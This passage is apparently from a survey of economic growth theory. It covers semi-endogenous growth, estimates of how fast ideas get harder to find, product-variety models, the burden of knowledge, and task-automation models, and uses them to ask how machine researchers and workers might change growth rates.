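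In Kremer's model, the population always equals output, Y, divided by ȳ, the output needed to keep one person alive. The number of machine workers would also be proportional to Y, on the same assumptions as for the machine researchers in the last section, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. Human populations rarely grow by more than about 3% a year, however much food they have. Factories could produce machines much faster, and owners would have no reason to want fewer machines as they got richer.

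Whether the restored loop is explosive depends on the power λ − β(1 − α). From American data for 1930 to 2015, Roodman calculated a β of about 4, which means ideas get harder to find quite fast. If λ is 1 and land's share is one third, the power is −⅓ and growth slows down. (Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may stop predicting explosive growth when a key parameter is set using recent data.) If land's share is one tenth, a figure Kremer used for an economy that also has capital, the power is 0.6 and growth explodes. The prediction therefore depends heavily on how much of output relies on land, minerals and other things that no economy can make more of, and the share in a farming society is a poor guide to the share in an economy of machines.

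In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson pointed out that the most plausible models predict accelerating growth when output affects population and steady growth when it does not. Steady growth is therefore what one would expect while higher output does not lead to more people, and it is weak evidence about what would happen if higher output led to more machines doing the work of people. This weakens the common objection that growth will probably stay steady because it has been steady for more than a century.

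The curve that gives 2047 was fitted mostly to centuries in which the feedback loop depended on people, so it cannot establish a date or show that machines would complete the loop. Kremer's population variable, P, counts people who could each farm, trade, teach and invent, and whose children could do the same, so a machine that does only some of those jobs adds less than one to P.

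## Why steady growth has needed ever more researchers, 1995 to 2022

Romer's equation makes growth proportional to the amount of research people do, so we can test it by comparing the number of researchers with the growth rate. Jones (1995) did this in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Since the early 1950s, the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown more than fivefold. The workforce had grown, and the share of it doing research had risen from about a quarter of 1% in 1950 to more than three quarters of 1% in 1993. Under Romer's equation, an economy growing by 2% a year at the start should have been growing by more than 10% a year at the end, but American productivity growth had not risen.

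Jones concluded that the equation for new ideas was wrong. He modified Romer's model so that growth still comes from research, but a given amount of research no longer produces a given rate of growth.

### The idea production function

Jones kept the general form given earlier:

dA/dt = νR^λ A^(1−β)

As before, A is technology, R is research effort, and ν is a constant that depends on the units. Romer had set β to zero, and Jones let it be larger.

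The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If ten laboratories try to develop the same drug and one succeeds first, the other nine have added little. Doubling the number of discoveries takes twice as many researchers if λ = 1, and four times as many if λ = 0.5.

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology improves. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of technology, g:

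g = νR^λ / A^β

If β is zero, A drops out of the equation, and a fixed research staff raises technology by the same percentage every year. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still help researchers, but not enough to keep that percentage from falling. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. If β is above 1, the absolute amount shrinks too.

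Now suppose technology grows at a constant rate. The right-hand side must then be constant as well, so R^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast. If research effort grows at the rate g_R, then R^λ grows at λ·g_R, and in the same way A^β grows at β·g. Setting the two equal gives

g = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R

The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which technology eventually rises after a permanent 1% increase in research effort. An economy that starts away from this path moves towards it. If technology is growing faster than r·g_R, A^β outpaces R^λ and growth slows, while if it is growing more slowly, growth picks up.

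Steady growth in technology therefore requires steady growth in research effort. If the number of researchers stays constant, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because it comes from research that people choose to do but lasts only while research effort keeps growing. A subsidy that moves people into research raises growth temporarily and leaves technology at a higher level. In Romer's model, the same subsidy would raise growth permanently.

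The share of people working in research cannot exceed 100 percent, so in the long run research effort can grow only as fast as the population. Long-run growth is then r times population growth. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, a review of this branch of theory, warned against applying the formula to one country at a time, because countries use each other's inventions. The relevant population is the combined population of all the countries that produce new ideas.

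In Lucas's model, better researchers could take the place of more researchers, because skill grows by a constant percentage for ever. Jones thought there was essentially no evidence for such growth. It would mean that a child whose parents have twice as much human capital learns twice as much in an hour of school. If each year of education instead makes a researcher 5% more productive, and researchers always get 20 years of it, they are always more productive than untrained workers by the same factor.

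Solow's complaint about models that need an exponent of exactly 1 could also be made here, since steady growth now requires population to grow in proportion to its own size. Jones replied that this proportionality is a fact of biology. Twice as many cells produce twice as many new ones when they divide, and people also reproduce in proportion to their numbers. This seems a much better foundation than an assumption about how learning or research works, although it does not guarantee that population growth stays positive.

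The formula also holds when other parts of the model change. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) modelled research that uses spending as well as people, and knowledge that becomes obsolete. Long-run growth still depended on population growth, while the efficiency of research and the share of resources devoted to it changed only the level of income. But if new ideas become hard enough to find, an economy with unusually advanced technology cannot replace knowledge as fast as it becomes obsolete. Its technology then falls back, which makes discoveries easier again, and the economy can swing between periods of high and low innovation. They described the parameter values that produce the more complex swings as a stress test of the theory, not as estimates.

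### How fast ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether β is zero, both for the whole American economy and for individual products. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. With λ at 1, this equals ν/A^β, which stays constant as technology improves only if β is zero. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of skilled workers. This gives the number of skilled workers that all the spending could have hired, even though some of it went on equipment.

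"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses total factor productivity (TFP) to measure technology across the whole economy. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose about 23-fold while TFP growth drifted down. Research productivity fell by an average of 5.1% a year, halving roughly every 14 years, while TFP rose by a little over 1.6% a year. Each 1% improvement in technology therefore went with a fall of about 3.1% in research productivity, and that ratio is β. An economy with twice the technology would need 2^3.1 times as many researchers, or between eight and nine times as many, to keep growing at the same rate.

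Computer chips allow a cleaner test, because engineers can count transistors. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or 35% growth a year. That rate held for decades, but by the end of the period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If β had been zero, the extra researchers would have made chip density grow 18 times as fast. There were about 21 doublings, so each took about 15% more research effort than the one before. Solving 2^(21β) = 18 gives a β of about 0.2.

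This low figure is easy to misread. Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year, which is faster than in the economy as a whole. The reason β is small is that chip density rose so much while this was happening. The figure also refers to transistors per chip, and doubling those does far less for income than doubling TFP. (Later work nevertheless uses such estimates for single technologies to calculate when feedback between AI and research would become explosive.)

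The table gives results for these and other fields. For each crop, the two figures come from a narrower and a wider count of the relevant research.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 4.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6 or 4 |
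| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −1 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | no estimate |

Cotton, with the wider count, is the only case in the table where research productivity rose. Bloom and colleagues also found it falling in research on cancer and heart disease, measured by changes in mortality, and in the accounts of publicly listed companies. A different wage series would change the size of the declines but not the overall pattern. If researchers' pay had risen one percentage point a year faster than they assumed, the same spending would have paid for fewer researchers. Every annual decline in the table would then be one percentage point smaller, and β for the whole economy would be 2.5.

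The estimate for the whole economy is less certain than the one for chips. As the first section explained, TFP measures more than ideas. Jones also suspected that official figures undercount research. They mostly leave out the effort of starting a new company, and most of the recorded R&D is in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers. Some economists, including Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), accept that research has grown much faster than productivity but deny that scarcer ideas are the reason.

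The size of r is better known than λ or β separately. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, reported that if λ is three quarters instead of 1, the same evidence gives a β of about 2. Both pairs put r at roughly a third. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, used a simpler method. Dividing the annual growth rate of technology (1.61%) by that of research effort (4.2%) gives 0.38.

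### Where past American growth came from

If r is a third and population grows by 1% a year, the formula gives long-run growth of about 0.3% a year. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. Jones explained the difference by adding up the changes that raise income only once but take decades to have their full effect.

| Source | Percentage points of yearly growth | Limit |
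|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Years in school cannot exceed a lifetime |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Better matching of people and capital to uses | 0.3 | Matching can at best become perfect |
| Growth of the population | 0.3 | None, as long as the population grows |

Some of these figures are firmer than others. The share of the population in work rose from around 55% to around 62%, which is a simple count. The 0.5 points for schooling again come from what an extra year of education adds to earnings, and compare with 0.3 in Jones's earlier estimate, which covered output per hour. Jones said his figure for better matching was only provisional. He relied mainly on a study by Hsieh and colleagues, which found that declining discrimination against women and Black Americans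 had added 0.3 points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. Another study found that American manufacturing had become worse at allocating resources, though much of that change may be measurement error.

That leaves 1.0 point for new ideas. Jones assumed that r is a third and that the labour force grew by 1% a year, so population growth accounts for 0.33 points and the rising share of workers in research for the other 0.67. He assumed a value for r because the data cannot distinguish high returns with slow growth in research from low returns with fast growth. If r were a half, each source would account for 0.5 points, and three quarters of the growth since 1950 would still have come from sources that must eventually run out.

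Schooling has already levelled off, with about 85% of young Americans finishing high school and about a third finishing a four-year college course. The share of workers in research has far more room to grow. If it started at 0.75% and grew by 2% a year, it would take about 130 years to reach 10%. Few people may be suited to research, but many have never had the chance to do it. Jones pointed to talented people in China and India, and to women, whom earlier barriers kept from becoming inventors. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), a paper for the Jackson Hole symposium, he again warned that these sources of growth are inherently temporary.

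The accounting shows that Americans kept growth steady at 2% by putting more and more effort into schooling and research, so the steady rate was not evidence of an economy in balance. As these sources of growth fade, new researchers supplied by AI would have to make up for them before they could raise the growth rate.

### When the population shrinks

The last row of the accounting table may not hold either. According to United Nations figures from 2019, fertility was 1.8 births per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China and in high-income countries on average, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Keeping a population constant takes slightly more than two births per woman. Jones asked what growth models predict if the world's population eventually falls.

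A small but constant population keeps finding ideas forever, and its income rises without limit, though more and more slowly. But if a population shrinks by 1% a year, all its future research adds up to only what it would do in 100 years at its current size.

If λ = 1, A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to that year's research. With β at 3 and technology growing by 1% a year today, a year of research at today's level raises A³ by 3% of its present value. A hundred such years raise it to four times its present value. Technology, its cube root, is then 1.59 times today's level and never improves further, so income per person ends up about 60% higher than now. With λ at three quarters and β at 2, it ends up about 90% higher. Under Romer's equation, income also stagnates, but at 2.7 times today's level. Jones called this outcome the Empty Planet, after Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson's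 book about falling fertility.

He also modelled a case in which parents choose how many children to have and the government can influence that choice. If the government acts early enough, the economy can return to a path of growing population and income, but if it waits too long, even the best policy from then on ends in stagnation. All these results assume that only people find ideas. Machines that did research would break the link between births and growth, provided that the number of machines kept rising.

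### Ten times the researchers, once or continuously

How much machines would help depends on whether they add researchers once or keep adding them. Take λ = 1 and r = 0.32, which follows from a β of about 3.1, and suppose that a machine researcher is a perfect substitute for a human one. Research effort has been growing by 4% a year, so technology grows by 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3% a year. (Growth rates in this example compound continuously.)

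Then AI multiplies research effort by ten overnight, after which research effort goes back to growing by 4% a year. Since λ is 1, technology immediately grows ten times as fast, at almost 13% a year. But the difficulty of finding new ideas also starts to rise much faster. The table shows what happens next.

| Years after the jump | Growth of technology | Technology compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
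| 0 | 12.8% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.36 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 1.55 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 1.77 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 2.00 |
| In the end | 1.3% | 2.09 |

Growth falls halfway back to its old rate in less than two and a half years. Having ten times as many researchers eventually makes technology about 2.1 times (10^0.32) as good as it would have been. This gain is very large by historical standards, and much of it arrives within a decade, but it is still a level effect.

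How quickly growth fades depends mostly on β. Jones calculated how long growth takes to fall halfway back to 1% a year after rising to 2%. It takes 14 years with β at 3 and 203 years with β at 0.2, the figure for chips. λ matters more for the initial burst. With λ at three quarters, ten times as many researchers make growth only 5.6 times as fast at first, because many of them duplicate each other's work.

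Now suppose there is no jump, but machines make research effort grow by 25% a year instead of 4%, doubling about every three years. Technology growth then rises from 1.3% a year to 3.2% after five years and 5.6% after ten, and settles at 0.32 × 25, or 8%, which doubles technology roughly every nine years. Research effort overtakes its level in the tenfold-jump case after about 11 years. Technology does so after about 16 years, and the gap then widens without limit.

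So in this theory, the rate at which machine researchers multiply matters more than how many there are at the start. A company that could run a million of them on the first day, but could not add computers or improve the machines afterwards, would produce a burst of progress that faded. Better machines raise R just as additional ones do, because R measures effective research effort. A new system that does twice the work of the old one on the same computers doubles the machines' part of R.

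An earlier example had the number of machine researchers doubling every two years. In Romer's equation, this raised growth from 2% to 64% within a decade, and growth kept rising after that. With r at 0.32, the same doubling raises growth to about 11% a year, where it stays. For growth to keep accelerating, research effort has to grow at an ever faster rate. Better technology can help fund this by making the economy richer, but with β at 3.1, each 1% improvement in technology must lead to 3.1% more research effort just to keep growth from slowing.

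## Two other explanations, more products and longer training, 1998 to 2026

In semi-endogenous theory, extra researchers have not sped up growth because ideas get harder to find. Economists have also proposed that researchers may have spread out over a growing number of products, or that they may need so much training that each one contributes less.

### More people, more products

Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the first idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who studied the history of ships. Gilfillan noticed in the 1930s that inventors often solve the same problem in many different ways at about the same time. He found 20 ways of guiding a piston rod in one book and 18 radically different methods of contraception in another. Young argued that a larger market supports more of these alternatives. Consumers like the choice, but each alternative needs its own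 researchers to improve it, so research can expand with the market without any single product improving faster.

Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Peter Howitt published models based on the same mechanism in 1998 and 1999. Economists call these models the second wave of endogenous growth models.

A simple version has L people and M products. Each product needs F workers to design, improve and manage it, however many units it sells. Its maker has a temporary monopoly and keeps a fraction 1/σ of sales after paying production workers. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between products, and the easier it is for customers to switch, the less a company can charge above cost. All spending comes from wages, so each company's sales equal the wages of L/M people. New companies enter until the fraction they keep only just covers the F workers, which gives

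M = L/(σF)

If σ is 4 and F is 5, there is one product for every 20 people. A million people have 50,000 products, and two million have 100,000. If two of the five workers on each product are researchers, that number is also the same in both economies. With R researchers in total, the quality of each product, q, grows at the rate

growth rate of q = ν · R/M

If ν is 0.8%, quality grows by 1.6% a year at any population size. A wider choice of products also makes people better off, in proportion to M^(1/(σ−1)). With population growing at the rate n, income per person grows at

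g = ν · R/M + n/(σ − 1)

When the population grows by 1% a year, variety adds a third of a percentage point to growth, bringing the total to 1.9%. If the population stops growing, growth falls only to 1.6%, whereas in semi-endogenous theory it would fade to zero. A policy that permanently raises research per product also raises growth permanently, as in Romer's model.

### Whether falling research productivity refutes these models

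The equation for q seems to conflict with the findings of Bloom and colleagues, because chips and crops needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, answered with a model in which every product eventually runs out of possible improvements and a new one replaces it. For example, engineers developed film cameras from simple boxes into single-lens reflex cameras until little remained to improve. Digital cameras then gave them sensors and software to work on. Researchers who follow only one product see its improvements run out but can miss the new product that replaces it.

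Aghion and colleagues fitted their model to data on American workplaces from 2015 to 2019. In the fitted model, a product has about a one in five chance each year of running out of improvements. Growth in income per person falls from 2% to 1.78% a year if population growth falls from 1% to zero. They offered these figures as an illustration rather than a rigorous estimate.

In the model, a new product starts at 87% of the current average quality, however high that average has become. If each replacement started at the quality of the original, as if digital cameras had been no better than the first film cameras, the earlier progress would be lost and growth would come only from variety. Steady growth therefore depends on an exact proportion here too. There is evidence that newer American factories start out more productive than older ones did, but this doesn't show that starting quality keeps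 pace exactly with the average.

A bigger problem is that the share of American workers in research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. If the number of products had only kept pace with the population, research per product would have tripled too, and quality should have grown three times as fast. Aghion and colleagues counter with a 2006 study by Christopher Laincz and Peretto, which found that the number of research workers per American firm was roughly stable. The two findings are hard to reconcile.

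The economist Philip Trammell thinks research productivity has fallen mostly, but not entirely, because ideas are getting harder to find. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, he described another possible explanation, which he attributed to the economist James Bessen. Ideas may be as easy to find as ever, but more research may go into taking customers from rivals, which adds little to total output.

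### Why fewer products would mean faster growth

Trammell also noticed a very strange implication of almost all second-wave models. If a growing range of products dilutes research, an economy could speed up growth by making fewer kinds of product. He described this in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a summary of his 2025 paper *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety*.

The simple version above shows how. Take the economy with a million people, 50,000 products and 100,000 researchers, and suppose the government closes some product lines and moves their researchers to the rest. (Growth rates in the table compound continuously.)

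| Products kept | Immediate change in output | Growth of quality | Time to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 1.6% a year | – |
| Half | −21% | 3.2% a year | 14 years |
| One in ten | −54% | 16% a year | 5 years |
| One in a hundred | −78% | 160% a year | 1 year |

After ten years, the economy that kept one product in a hundred would produce more than a million times as much as the one that kept them all. By shrinking its range of products towards zero, an economy could reach any level of output arbitrarily quickly. In practice, researchers can't change products instantly and nobody can make a thousandth of a product, but the gain would still be very large. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, estimates that permanently returning to the variety of early modern times would be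 equivalent to a roughly hundredfold rise in the level of consumption.

Any country, or even a single large firm, could have tried this. Trammell concluded that defenders of these models have two possible responses, which lead to different predictions about AI.

One is to assume that extra research on a single product quickly stops helping. Young's original model does this and is the only second-wave model Trammell found that avoids the problem. In it, the labour needed to develop a product rises exponentially with the size of the improvement, so ten times the labour adds a fixed amount to the next improvement and a hundred times adds only twice that. In the extreme case, each product has a maximum rate of improvement, however many researchers work on it. Aghion and colleagues added such a limit to their model after Trammell and Charles Jones pointed out the problem, and set the limit high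 enough not to affect the market outcome.

If machines did all the work, including building more machines, their number would grow exponentially at constant efficiency, as in the AK model. If research can improve the efficiency of machine-building by at most 5% a year, the growth rate can also rise by at most 5% a year. At that maximum, growth of 10% would become 20% after 14 years and 40% after 28. Output would follow a double exponential, which accelerates without limit but stays finite at every date. In the explosive equation with ε = 1, output becomes infinite ten years after growth reaches 10%.

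The Stanford working paper calls the assumption behind this first escape empirically questionable. The assumption also leaves little for the growing range of products to explain, because if extra researchers on a product achieve almost nothing, a larger population would not speed up growth much even if the range stayed the same.

The other option is to accept the strange result and conclude that economies have always wasted most of their research, because every inventor needs a separate product to profit from. AI researchers could then bring extremely fast growth just by coordinating to concentrate on a few products, without building anything or being cleverer or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell finds this option much less plausible, but he returned to the idea in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*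 (2026), noting that AI models would presumably not leave a company to start a competitor.

That report mainly extends the idea of a speed limit to research in general. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to test one round of changes before designing the next. Trammell therefore defined effective research as the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current tools can use at once. If those tools improve as fast as machine researchers multiply, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly, explosive growth may come later, or AI may only raise growth to a higher steady rate. Researchers have barely begun to measure how fast these tools improve.

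### The burden of knowledge

Longer training is another explanation for why more researchers have not meant faster growth. Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) began *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008) from the fact that nobody is born knowing what earlier generations discovered. An owner can hand over a machine intact, but a person has to learn a skill from the beginning, at a limited speed. Lucas had assumed that each generation starts from a level of skill proportional to what the previous one reached. In Benjamin Jones's account, each generation starts with very little and has more to learn than the last.

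Researchers can respond by studying longer, which leaves less time for research, or by learning a narrower field and relying on colleagues for the rest. The microprocessor, for example, began as Ted Hoff's idea, which he developed with Stan Mazor. Neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin.

Benjamin Jones looked for these responses in 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and rose in all 36 technology fields. Inventors who worked alone became steadily less likely to change fields between patents. Jones also obtained birth dates for about 56,000 inventors from a public website. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.

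Fields with more accumulated knowledge had larger teams and narrower specialists, but their inventors did not start later. Jones argues that because people choose their field, few would enter one that required more years of study for the same income, so its researchers specialise more instead of studying longer.

The inventors with known birth dates were not a random sample, and cheaper communication might also have made teams larger. But the three trends fit together well, and each appears in most kinds of technology.

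They also allow a rough estimate of how much the burden matters. If a research career runs from age 30 to 65, starting 0.66 years later each decade removes about 0.2% of research time a year. The number of inventors per patent rises by about 1.2% a year. Together, these come to 1.4% a year, compared with the 5.1% annual fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole American economy. This suggests that the burden accounts for perhaps a quarter of the decline, although a patent is not a fixed amount of progress.

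The cause of the decline affects how much AI can help. If people have already made the easier discoveries, machines will find the remaining ones harder too. If people must learn more before they can contribute, a machine that has already learned it all avoids the problem. Ideas in a library are non-rival, but people must study them before building on them, so human capital limits how useful the existing stock of ideas is. If machines removed the quarter of the decline estimated above, β would fall from 3.1 to about 2.3, and the returns to research, r, would rise from 0.32 to 0.43. Machine research effort growing by 25% a year would then sustain technology growth of 11% a year instead of 8%.

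Ekerdt and Wu (2025) studied a related effect, the fall in average researcher quality as the profession grows. The people best suited to research may enter it first, so each expansion brings in less able people. Suppose ability is very unequal, so that the top 0.75% of workers are on average 31% less able than the top 0.25%. Expanding from the smaller group to the larger then triples the number of researchers but only about doubles effective research. Counting researchers without adjusting for their ability would make ideas look harder to find than they are. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by a skilled wage, which partly corrects for this if less able researchers earn less. Copies of an AI system do not have this problem because they are all equally able.

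### Machines that know every field

In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Benjamin Jones described newer evidence that researchers are becoming confined to their specialities. The further scientists and inventors move from their previous work, the less impact their papers and patents have, and the penalty was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s. A language model is trained on text from almost every field, so it can combine ideas from more fields than one person could master. Jones also gave the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that was trained on the known stable materials and generated about ten times as many new candidates. He cautioned that a candidate is usually only the start of a research project.

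Breadth does not guarantee variety, however, because copies of one model share the same biases, as Trammell pointed out. He thought a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more diverse eventually.

If people form teams because each knows only part of a subject, AI that supplies the missing parts should make teams smaller. In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) found no detectable effect on the number of authors per paper through 2025, before researchers widely used coding agents. In his model, AI first enlarges teams, because a laboratory takes on more work when work is cheaper, and then shrinks them as it takes over nearly all the tasks. If researchers adopt AI almost completely, he expects teams in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science to peak around 2027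 or 2028.

Firms may not use this breadth to pursue more ambitious ideas. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci modelled firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger advances when they succeed. AI makes them easier, but it also helps competitors, so a successful firm loses its monopoly sooner. A monopoly lasts ten years on average if rivals have a 10% chance of replacing the product each year, and two years if the chance is 50%. Under some conditions, firms attempt more radical research as AI starts to take over tasks, then turn to small improvements once it has taken over enough. Growth can still rise, because the small improvements come more often.

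Joshua Gans, whose work Bazzichi and colleagues review, predicted the reverse order. In his models, moderately capable AI encourages incremental research in well-understood areas, and only very capable AI makes novel research more attractive. These predictions depend heavily on the assumed incentives. Early evidence is mixed. Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied narrowed by nearly 5%. But after AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, researchers did more work on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

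Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, considered a different risk, that AI filters out knowledge people would have found useful. In their model, AI condenses the stock of knowledge, N, into a smaller amount, x = N/A, where A is the level of AI technology. Researchers then use x to create new ideas. With too little knowledge they have nothing to combine, and with too much they cannot think clearly. If x̂ is the ideal amount, the model makes research productivity proportional to

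exp(−b · [ln(x/x̂)]²)

where b measures how much it matters to have the right amount. If b is 0.5, researchers with half or twice the ideal amount are 21% less productive, and those with ten times the ideal amount are 93% less productive. Faster progress in AI makes research more productive when x is very low or very high. In between lies what Mi and colleagues call an AI trap, where faster AI progress lowers research productivity because the filtering removes too much that is useful.

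Even in the trap, faster AI progress raises long-run growth, though more people have to work in research. For x to stay constant, knowledge must grow at the same rate as AI improves, so the speed of AI progress sets the growth rate of technology, and adding people does not change that growth rate.

The model assumes that only the human brain can produce new ideas, which is no longer true. In January 2026, an AI system produced a formal proof resolving an open problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and by the end of June a public list cited by Fourie recorded dozens of open problems that AI had fully resolved. When machines create ideas as well as condense them, the amount of knowledge one human brain can handle no longer limits research.

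## Machines as substitute workers and researchers, 1998 to 2021

The models so far cannot represent a machine that takes over only part of a job. Economists therefore divided production and research into tasks and asked what happens as machines do more of them.

### Output as a list of tasks

Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper that became a book chapter in 2019, gave it a simple form. (The two Joneses are Benjamin and Charles, from the earlier sections.) Making a shirt, for example, takes cutting, sewing, transport and bookkeeping. People can do all of these tasks, and machines can do the ones that someone has worked out how to automate. If σ between tasks is 1 and machines do a fraction f of them, output is

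Y = A · K^f · L^(1−f)

Automation therefore raises the exponent on capital, which is also capital's share of income. It speeds up growth too, because more of production uses an input that the economy can accumulate. If A grows at the rate g and machines do a fraction f of the tasks, output per person grows at g/(1 − f). With g at 1%, output per person grows by 1.5% a year when f is a third, 2% when it is half, and 10% when it is nine tenths.

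Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so under this model growth and capital's share of income should both have risen steeply. But American growth has stayed near 2% a year, and labour's share has fallen only modestly.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offered one solution in 2018: economies also invent new tasks. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version, new tasks continually replace old ones. At first only people can do the new tasks, and they produce more in them than in the old ones. If inventors create tasks as fast as they automate them, machines always do the same fraction of the work, and the growth rate and income shares stay constant.

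The search for profit brings the rates of automation and new task creation closer together. When inventors have automated more tasks than the existing machines can do, automating another earns nothing for now. When new tasks appear faster than old ones are automated, machines are concentrated in a narrow range of old work, and automating something else becomes more valuable. This fits the historical record, in which most types of job have disappeared and others have replaced them. But it depends on people being better than machines at new tasks for a while, and an AI system that learned new work as quickly as people do would remove that advantage.

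### Hanson's machine workers

Robin Hanson, who described economic history as a series of jumps, had already modelled machines that can do any job. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a first version, and the full model appeared in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which Trammell and Korinek date to 2001. With his example values, output is

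Y = A · L^0.25 · K^0.5 · M^0.02

Here M stands for ordinary computers and K for all other capital, including education. L counts people and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents add up to only 0.77, which is consistent with land and other fixed inputs accounting for the remaining 0.23.

At first a machine worker costs more than a person, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise in line with output per person. But computer prices keep falling, and eventually a machine worker costs less than a person. Firms then build as many as they want, and competition ties wages to the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, so do wages. People can still become richer if they own a constant share of the capital.

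Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% and computer prices halve every two years, a fall of 34.7% a year with continuous compounding. Before machines replace workers, the growth rate is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.52) = 4.3%

Afterwards the weight of 0.25 moves from people to computers, and growth becomes

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.77) = 45%

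The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Almost all of the increase in growth comes from the falling price of computers. If machine workers replaced people but the price of the machines stopped falling, the second formula would give 1% / 0.23, or 4.3%, the same growth rate as before.

Growth also slows if customers insist that humans do some jobs. If those jobs keep a weight of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months, and wages rise with output instead of collapsing.

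In a second version, Hanson let computers take over one job at a time, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. The change could still be quick. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and the advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up. If output per person is growing by 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in about four years.

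Hanson considered these estimates conservative because they assume technology improves at a fixed speed. When he assumed instead that technology improves with production experience, moving a weight of just 0.01 from people to machines made growth accelerate without limit. Such extreme sensitivity is a reason to distrust this version of the model. Hanson also cited his own projection from past jumps in growth, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one or two years, but this has not happened.

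### Steady growth with almost everything automated

In Zeira's model, cheap machines can make up for scarce labour because σ is 1. Aghion and colleagues set it below 1, so that tasks need each other. If σ is 0.5, each automated task gets K/f units of capital, each remaining task gets L/(1 − f) units of labour, and output is

Y = 1 / [f²/K + (1 − f)²/L]

Output cannot exceed L/(1 − f)², however much capital the economy has. With one unit of labour, the ceiling is 4 when machines do half the tasks, 100 when they do 90%, and 10,000 when they do 99%. Automating another task raises the ceiling because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, but it also leaves fewer machines for each automated task. In the terms of the first section, automation multiplies labour, which Uzawa showed is necessary for steady growth.

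If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, they do half of all tasks after 69 years and 90% after 230. Because the ceiling depends on the square of 1 − f, it rises by 2% a year, and in the long run output per person does too. With the investment rate of 20% and wear of 5% from the first section, capital's share of income settles at (2% + 5%)/20%, or 35%. People still receive the other 65% as the fraction of tasks they do approaches zero.

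The reason is Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in one industry and slowly in another, the fast industry's products become cheap. If customers need both products, they spend a growing share of their money on the slow one. Farming, for example, has become vastly more productive and shrunk to a small part of rich economies, while live performance has hardly become more productive and costs much more than it used to. In the task model, the work that people still do corresponds to the slow industry.

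AI that sped up automation would permanently raise growth in this model. If machines took over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, growth would be 4% and capital's share 45%. But if they took over more than 7.5% a year, the economy could not build machines fast enough for all the newly automated tasks. Growth would then stay at 15%, the AK rate with these numbers, and labour's share would fall to zero.

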